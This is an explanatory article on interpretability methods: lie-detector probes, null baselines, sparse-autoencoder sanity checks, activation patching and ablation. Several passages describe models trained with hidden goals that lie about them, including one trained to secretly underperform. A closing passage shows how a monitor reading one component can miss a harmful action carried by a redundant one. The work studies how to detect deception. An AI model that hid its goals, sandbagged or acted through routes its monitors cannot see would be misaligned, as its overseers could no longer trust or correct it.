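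For Gemma-3-4b, a classifier trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions was 99% accurate on the original data but only 24% accurate on the cleaned AdvBench requests, misclassifying about three-quarters of these harmless prompts as malicious. In PCA plots for three models, the cleaned prompts clustered with the harmful ones. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to 83%. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did almost as well as the activation-based ones on the original data.

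The recovery doesn't identify exactly which features the classifiers used, because rephrasing may have introduced a new style that happened to look harmless. The odd wording of some replacements could also have influenced the classifiers. But a detector of harmful meaning should not have classified most of the cleaned prompts as malicious.

When asked directly, the models themselves classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the classifiers fail to use this understanding. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts as well would have been a stronger test, because a model could also recognise the originals by their form.

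### Deciding which answers are lies

Every test of a lie detector needs someone to label the lies, and how they define a lie can change the result. If a model playing a flat-earther denies that the Earth is round, von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie, because the falsehood could do users the same harm whatever the model's reason for it. Under the philosophical account that requires deceptive intent, the answer is a performance rather than a lie. A low probe score on that answer is therefore an error under the first definition but may be correct under the second.

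Intent is even harder to label, because a false answer could be a mistake, the model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, and the probe can't be used to validate its own labels. Luikham labelled instructed responses by their instructions and used another language model to judge the spontaneous ones. The judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions, but both had only the text to go on, so their agreement shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

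Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond by dropping intent. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for belief:

1. The context clearly supports the belief, as when a tool has just returned the relevant fact.
2. The model states the belief under neutral conditions but contradicts it under pressure.
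3. The model could have done well in training only by learning the belief.

They trained probes almost entirely on falsehoods of the first kind, then tested them on models that other training had given hidden goals. In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, and only one of them was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between prompts, because the wording can't explain the result.

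The probe could be detecting a rehearsed denial rather than a lie, because the lying model had been trained to deny that particular goal and the honest model had not. Testing the probe on a model trained to deny a goal it doesn't have would separate the two explanations.

The third kind of evidence was hard to interpret for a model trained to secretly underperform at maths. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, and Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. When the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also made the denials contradict the visible context, which is the kind of statement the probe was trained on. They may be right that the label was wrong, and a second method of reading activations supports their argument. But a probe can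 hardly fail the test if researchers question labels only when the probe disagrees with them.

Defenders of probes can reply that a detector doesn't need to read intentions to be useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that a detector of knowing falsehoods catches many of the worst kinds of misbehaviour, even though it misses misleading truths. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception an organisation fears most. The best probes for their ten datasets had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

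Suppose that 10 of 10,000 responses are lies, and a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. Reviewers would read about 110 flagged responses instead of all 10,000 and find nine or ten of the lies. The probe would be useful even if it were partly detecting text about deception, as long as the lies continued to contain such text. But the absence of a flag is poor evidence of honesty, because a confound can make a probe miss an entire class of lies. The probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested missed denials of hazardous knowledge for this reason.

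## Random networks, shuffled labels and matched controls

Most of the scores so far have been compared with guessing, which is too low a baseline for a claim about what a model has learned. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit meaningless labels, and patterns in text reach the activations of even an untrained network. A better baseline is the score from the same analysis of a null model, meaning a system or dataset known to lack the proposed mechanism.

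### Labels that mean nothing

The lying experiment produced 1,000 activations of 4,000 numbers each. If the researcher replaced the real labels with a coin toss for each activation, a linear probe could still separate heads from tails perfectly on those activations.

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of giving two labels to p points in n dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce:

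separable labellings = 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n−1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The formula implies that a boundary can reproduce every labelling when p is at most n, and exactly half of them when p = 2n, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) restates. With 4,000 numbers per activation, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,000 activations and half of the possible labellings of 8,000.

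The formula assumes that the points have no special alignments. Real activations often vary mainly along a smaller number of dimensions, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when the assumption fails. Even so, perfect separation of the training data is very weak evidence when the activations have more dimensions than the dataset has examples.

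A probe that has fitted coin-toss labels falls to about 50% accuracy on new prompts, but one that has memorised something that recurs in those prompts can still score well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a check for this kind of memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. To succeed, a probe had to recognise the word and memorise its tag.

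A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because that probe could memorise random tags almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the real ones.

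The control score also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method was the least selective of three when measured by the gap between real and control scores, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. It therefore questioned the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The check is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations. For example, in a lie dataset that reuses the same facts, a researcher could give each fact one random label for all its prompts and measure how well each probe learns these labels.

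### Ranking the real result among null results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that works with many kinds of null. The researcher runs the analysis once on the real model and then on B null versions, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the lie probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and 3 of 100 null versions score at least 0.80, then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both counts because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 results. Without this correction, a researcher whose probe beat all of only five null versions would report p = 0.

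The test is valid for any number of null versions B, but the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 null versions and 0.0099 for 100. A researcher who tests 40 layers separately and divides the usual 5% threshold by 40 needs a p of at most 0.00125, and so at least 799 null versions. Using each network's best layer as its result requires fewer null versions, because it leaves only one test. The researcher then has to repeat the search for the best layer in every null version, or the comparison will be biased in favor of the real result.

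The choice of null determines what the p-value means. In the table below, an embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

| Null | What the researcher changes | What a result that beats it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random and keeps the activations | The activations are related to the label somehow |
| Random weights | Replaces all the weights, including the embeddings | Training added something to what the text and the architecture provide |
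| Random weights with trained embeddings | Replaces the layers but keeps the embeddings | The trained layers added something to what the embeddings contain |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Uses copies of the model saved earlier in training | Later training added something |

In the lying experiment, a probe that detects only the word "lie" in the prompts would easily outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels, because shuffling breaks the connection between the label and everything in the prompt. It might well not outperform a probe trained on a network with random weights. Such a network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can often detect the word there too.

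None of these nulls requires training another large model. Shuffling reuses the recorded activations, and a random network only has to process the prompts once. Partly trained checkpoints also take little compute to use if the developer saved and released them.

### Sentiment, grammar and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three standard probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

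Linear probes predicted whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Their input was the activations of BERT, a Google language model, averaged over each sentence. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the randomly reinitialised ones at any layer. This is probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "superb" different activations, and a probe can learn from labelled examples which words go with bad reviews.

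Probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. All of BERT's layers seemed informative compared with a baseline that always chose the most common part of speech. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

An earlier study used probes to argue that language models contain a map of the world. A replication trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The null networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random weights in all later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe predicted about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before any layer had processed the names. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained layers gave a slightly higher R² than the random ones.

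By the final layers, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' average, which is strong evidence that the layers had learned something about location. But the standard deviation is the spread among random networks, which may be very small, so the figure doesn't measure how much the layers learned. Much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings. This challenges the claim that the layers built the map, but not the broader claim that Pythia learned geography, because the embeddings were also learned in training.

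A layer that doesn't outperform any null baseline may still contain the information. The BERT layers that failed the grammar test contained plenty of information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. The test measures what training added to that. A null result may also reflect a lack of statistical power. If random networks average 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 7% of them will score at least 73%, so a trained model with a real gain of 3 points would miss the usual 5% threshold. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers even though no single layer passed.

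Equal probe scores also don't imply that a random network and a trained one use the information in the same way. A random network does nothing useful with the difference between "awful" and "superb", whereas a trained one may use it to predict the next word. The comparison with a random network matters when the claim is that the model learned to represent something, but not when someone only wants to sort reviews.

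### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how easily people or other models can describe its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 sampled features, based on passages where the feature was active. Each description's score measured how well the language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature.

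In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore captured something real, but it didn't depend on training.

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. Language may already be sparse, with any passage involving only a few of the many possible concepts. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the possible directions and z lists how active each one is, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Alternatively, random networks may make their inputs sparser. Toy experiments gave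 some support to both explanations, and the researchers left open which one matters more in language models.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features responded to more general ideas. In random models it stayed lower, so most of their features probably responded to only one word or a few. But entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, because it was also consistently high when the inputs were noise. To count as abstract, a feature needs a good description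 as well as high entropy.

Random versions of the smallest Pythia models, however, scored lower than trained ones, as did random networks in earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess. Random networks whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than networks with Pythia's actual starting weights did. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

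Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE on activations from a trained Gemma model. In a third version, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

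These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts by changing features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't be used to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The conclusion is sound, but the best baseline could learn more than the word "random" suggests. The 0.8 rule lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The versions with a truly fixed part did clearly worse on some measures. They reproduced 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing.

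SAEs with fixed random directions sometimes matched fully trained ones at predicting a concept from a single feature, with an accuracy of 0.70. This is another case of selection after the fact, because the test picked whichever of each SAE's 73,728 features best distinguished the concept. With that many features, some would do fairly well by luck.

In a second experiment that doesn't depend on random baselines, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variance. The fourth, the type that Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that generated them.

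### Search and scratchpads in latent reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input, in place of a word, and repeats this several times. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts. Nobody can read them directly, so researchers may try to infer the model's reasoning from patterns in them.

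Two such inferences concern the models Coconut and CODI. Coconut's developers gave it problems about networks of logical relations, in which the model must find the target that can be reached from a starting point. After the first latent thoughts, the model assigned probability to several possible next steps, and later it concentrated the probability on steps that led to the target. The developers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all nearby branches before going deeper. CODI's developers decoded its latent thoughts on arithmetic problems by passing them through the layer that normally predicts the next word. They often found intermediate results from the worked solution, and interpreted the latent thoughts as a scratchpad.

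Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced both patterns in models built from GPT-2 Small, then looked for them in controls that each lacked part of the proposed explanation:

- The pause model had Coconut's format and training schedule, but learned fixed vectors took the place of the latent thoughts. No activation was fed back, so the model had no recurrence.
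- The mixed-schedule model kept Coconut's recurrence but spent 30% of its training steps on stages out of order. Coconut normally replaces written reasoning with latent thoughts a little at a time.
- Two further controls were the original GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning.

The pattern taken as evidence of search also appeared in the pause model, which has no recurrence. In Coconut, the most probable candidate led to the target on 64% of problems at the start and 93% after four latent thoughts. In the pause model, the share rose from 65% to 97%. In the mixed-schedule model, which has recurrence, it fell from 91% to 71%. Only 182 problems were deep enough to test after four thoughts, compared with 461 at the start, but all the models were tested on the same problems. The pattern seems to depend more on the training schedule than on recurrence.

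The scratchpad pattern also appeared in the controls. The last column of the table gives the share of latent thoughts (in the pause model, the share of the fixed vectors' positions) that decoded to an intermediate result on the arithmetic task. The other columns give accuracy before and after Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts.

| Model | Logic problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed | Results decoded |
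|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 45.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| Pause (no recurrence) | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 62.1% |
| Mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 42.1% |

The pause model had the most decodable results and the lowest arithmetic accuracy. In CODI, about 70–75% of the latent thoughts at every second position decoded to a result, and almost none of the others did. Coconut and the GPT-2 trained on written reasoning also alternated, but less sharply.

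Aswal and colleagues also object that the results were not in order. In CODI, the first latent thought matched the first solution step on 64% of problems, but the third thought matched the third step on only 15%. This drop is weaker evidence for their objection than it looks. If CODI stores a result in every second thought, the second result belongs in the third thought, and the comparison would count it as a miss. A three-step solution also has no fifth step for the fifth thought to match.

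Removing the latent thoughts tests whether the model needs them. On the logic problems, Coconut lost one correct answer out of 500, so whatever produced the search pattern was not necessary for its answers. On arithmetic, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points for Coconut and 16 for CODI, so the latent thoughts mattered there. CODI and the mixed-schedule model had about the same share of decodable results, but the mixed-schedule model became 8 points more accurate without its latent thoughts, so that share did not predict whether a model needed them. The logic result doesn't prove that the latent thoughts are unused when present, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. This problem affects ablation in general.

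Even a large drop in accuracy would not establish that the model reasons through recurrence. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the pause model's arithmetic accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9% after they removed its fixed vectors. The pause model has no recurrence, so its accuracy may have fallen because it lost extra positions at which to compute, or because the input no longer matched the format it was trained on.

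The pause model might also be searching, since it can still process several branches in parallel at the extra positions, though without feeding the results back. The control therefore leaves open whether either model searches, but it does show that the pattern is poor evidence for search *through recurrence*, the mechanism that set Coconut apart.

### When a random network is too weak a control

Aswal and colleagues found decodable results in 41.5% of latent thoughts in CODI, 0.4% in the original GPT-2 and 62.1% in the pause model. If they had compared CODI only with the original GPT-2, they might reasonably have concluded that CODI's training had created a scratchpad. The pause model's higher rate shows why that would have been a mistake. In the Llama version, the weak control, the untouched model, would have been enough, because it scored 30.7% and CODI scored 30.2%. A weak control can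 refute an explanation by reproducing the pattern, but its failure to do so is only modest support for the explanation.

Random networks have the same weakness, because they lack both the proposed mechanism and everything else a model learns, including grammar, facts and topics. A deception probe that does better on a trained model than on 1,000 random ones could still be detecting threats, role-play or an unlikely answer. A trained model may represent all of these, while a random network can't represent them beyond the words themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes correcting for random networks as a low bar.

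A stronger control matches the model under study as closely as possible and lacks only the property being claimed. Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this when they compared a lying denial with an honest one, but only the lying model had been trained to give its denial.

Training a matched model may be impossible for an outside researcher or too expensive for a large system. A cheaper control uses the same model with instructions unrelated to honesty. The researcher could write 50 pairs, such as formal against casual or brief against detailed, build a direction from each pair, and run the full lie-detection analysis on each direction. If several of these directions separate lies from honest answers as well as the lie direction does, the lie direction's score is poor evidence that the model represents lying.

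The smallest possible p under the Monte Carlo formula would then be 1/51, or about 0.02. But the p-value is only valid if, when the claim is false, the honest-and-lying pair is no more likely to rank first than any other pair. If that pair's wording is longer, more emotional or closer to the test prompts, it has an advantage unrelated to lying, and the p-value will be too small. The researcher has to match the control pairs on those features first.

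## What interventions add, and where they mislead

A matched control can show that a pattern is specific to one kind of model, but not that the model uses the pattern. Ablation, patching and steering can test whether it does. They can support stronger claims than plots and probes can, but they can also create effects that never occur in ordinary runs and hide effects that do.

### Necessity and sufficiency

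A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it. It is sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs as usual. For the chatbot that lies on instruction:

- Ablation tests necessity. If deleting the lie direction makes the chatbot answer honestly, its lies depended on that direction under the conditions tested.
- Steering tests sufficiency. If adding the direction makes an honest chatbot lie, the direction was enough to cause the lie in that setting.
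- Activation patching can test either. Copying an activation from a lying run into an honest one tests sufficiency, and copying from an honest run into a lying one tests necessity.

A component can pass a test of necessity or sufficiency for an uninteresting reason. Deleting the final layer would stop a chatbot from lying, but it would also stop everything else the chatbot does. Adding a vector that raises the probability of "no" would make the chatbot answer falsely whenever the true answer is yes, without any deception. Passing one test also doesn't imply passing the other. *Case Studies*, a web page that rates well-known mechanistic claims, finds that most of the circuits it covers have evidence of necessity but not of sufficiency.

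### Controls for steering and ablation

Suppose adding the lie direction, scaled to a length of 5, raises the share of false answers from 4% to 40%. The researcher should then add 100 random vectors of length 5, one at a time, at the same layer and tokens. If these typically raise the share to 35%, almost any vector of that length disrupts the model. The steering experiment on QwQ-32B lacked this comparison, but Tiwari and colleagues' ablation experiment included a similar one with random features.

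Comparing an intervention with random vectors can rule out general disruption as the cause of its effect, but little else. In 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, with any given direction. A random push of length 5 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.08 along whichever direction the model uses to choose between yes and no. A direction from an unrelated contrast, such as formal against casual prompts, is a harder test because the model is more likely to use it for something.

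Testing pushes of several strengths, both along the direction and against it, also helps to detect disruption. If the direction controls lying, a stronger push along it should produce more lies, and a push against it should produce fewer. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the average bet rose slightly whichever way they pushed, which is not the pattern we would expect if the direction controlled betting. The researcher also needs to measure unrelated abilities at each strength. If the share of wrong answers in simple arithmetic also rises from 5% to 38%, the extra false answers are probably mistakes rather than lies.

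The changed activations should stay within their normal range. In the two-number example at the start, honest answers scored 2 on average and lies scored 7. Adding 5 to an honest score gives a typical lie score, but adding 50 gives a score that no prompt produces, and the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. The combination of numbers in an activation should also be normal. If two numbers are always equal, the pair (5, 1) is abnormal even though 5 and 1 are both common.

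Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its activation with zeros, its average, or its value on an unrelated prompt, and the choice can change the result. *Case Studies* describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for completing "Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance when averages replaced everything outside it, but less than 50% with other methods. The metric matters too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that component rankings can reverse when researchers measure probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

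### A patch that creates its own effect

Patching a whole component copies everything in it. Patching along a single direction v copies only the activation's score on v and leaves the rest alone. If v has length 1, and s and s′ are the scores in the original run and the source run, then

patched activation = h + (s′ − s)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even though the model never uses v to carry the information. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

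h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first number changes with the input but has no effect. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

We can now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so their scores on v differ by 4/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the second activation, which gives (3, 2, 1), an activation that no input produces. The output is then 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, as it would be if v carried the input. But the scores differ only because of the first number, which doesn't affect the output. The patch changed the output entirely through the second number, which is normally inactive.

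The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They searched inside the layer 8 MLP, which processes each token separately and which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8, the running total that every layer adds to.

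The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. Any direction in that space can be split into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead split the direction into the part that three important attention heads read and the part they don't. In the table, "preference lost" is the percentage fall in the gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

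| What was patched | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

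Removing the ignored part of the MLP patch eliminated most of its effect, and copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three corresponding patches worked. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the three heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel each other, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely. Their best evidence is that the search found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names.

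### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which they had helped to develop. They rejected the word "illusion" and argued that a good direction can contain an ignored part, because activations often vary in ways that don't affect later layers. In the three-number network, the good direction (0, 0, 1) has an ignored part of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction would lose 80% of its effect and fail the test.

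That figure depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The rescaled patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to (1, 0, 1), and the output is 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The bad direction also passes the test, because this small network's output depends on only one direction, and what remains of the bad direction lies along it. So the example shows that the test can fail to distinguish good directions from bad ones, though not for the reason given. In GPT-2, the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions, so the remaining parts of good and bad directions can point in different directions, which makes them easier for the test to distinguish.

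Wu and colleagues also argue that a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find any structure, since the model gets 91.6% right. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as losing about half the preference. But GPT-2 usually starts with a much stronger preference. Losing 46.7% of its average preference would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate Wu and colleagues' objection, arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component that consistently moves the odds this far could matter without flipping the answer on its own.

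A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The search could find any direction that makes the model give the second answer, and that direction would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, they flipped 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. A researcher who had patched only the direction in the MLP, and reported only the lost preference, could easily have concluded that the MLP carries a lot of it.

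### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the layer is ablated, including any response from later layers.

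For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it and so make the total effect larger. In one example, after the researchers ablated layer 18's attention, layer 20's attention contributed much more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

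Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in several model families. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left is scaled up:

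change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02×15 − 1.02×0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They studied one head closely on the tokens where it mattered most. The model divided by a smaller number on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and on 100% when they replaced it with zeros.

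A small ablation effect therefore shows that the model can manage without a component, but not that it normally does. The ablations of latent thoughts on logic problems had the same limitation. A researcher can measure the repair by repeating the ablation while holding every later component at its ordinary value, then comparing the two results. The average repair is also a poor guide, because Rushing and Nanda found that repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

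Later layers may counteract steering in a similar way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. The two layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly, and removing it sometimes led the next layer to supply part of what was missing.

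Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier work had to amplify some features to ten times their highest normal value before steering had much effect. They did not test this explanation on steering. If they are right, weak steering may fail because the next layer cancels it, while strong steering takes the activations far outside their normal range.

The correction also depends on the direction of the push. If the next layer responds to a small push Δ by adding λΔ, the push becomes (1 + λ)Δ. Among the directions that a layer wrote to most strongly, Patrawala and colleagues found values of λ clustered near −1, which cancels the push, and near 0.5, which enlarges it by half. Two pushes of length 5 could therefore have lengths of 0 and 7.5 one layer later. Matching the size of a random control to that of the steering vector where both enter the model may not be enough,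 so the researcher should also compare their sizes a few layers later.

### Two routes to one answer

Ablation can miss a component even when nothing compensates for it. Suppose a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two nodes, A and B, that each copy X. The output is Y = A OR B. When X is 1, both nodes are 1 and so is Y. Setting either node to 0 leaves Y at 1, and Y changes only when both are set to 0. A researcher who ablated one node at a time would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and either would have been enough.

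Searching for a circuit gives a different wrong answer. The circuits {A} and {B} each reproduce Y perfectly for both inputs when the other component is removed, and the full circuit {A, B} is equally accurate. Lan and colleagues describe a common requirement called minimality, under which removing any component must make the circuit worse. {A} and {B} each meet this requirement, but the full mechanism {A, B} does not, because either component can be removed without reducing accuracy.

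More data from ordinary runs can't help, because A and B are always equal. Four rules fit everything the researcher would see:

| A | B | Y = A | Y = B | Y = A AND B | Y = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first two rows occur naturally. The researcher must set A and B separately to produce the last two, which together identify one rule.

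This difference could matter for monitoring. If Y is a harmful action, a monitor that reads only A will make no errors as long as A and B agree. If further training stops A from copying X, the action continues through B and the monitor misses it. Testing for such cases takes a lot of compute, because a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to ablate, plus all the larger groups.

### Many explanations for one network

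In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could determine a unique set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual interpretability tests identify a unique explanation of a network. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

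One of the researchers' networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates each, about 45,500 in all.

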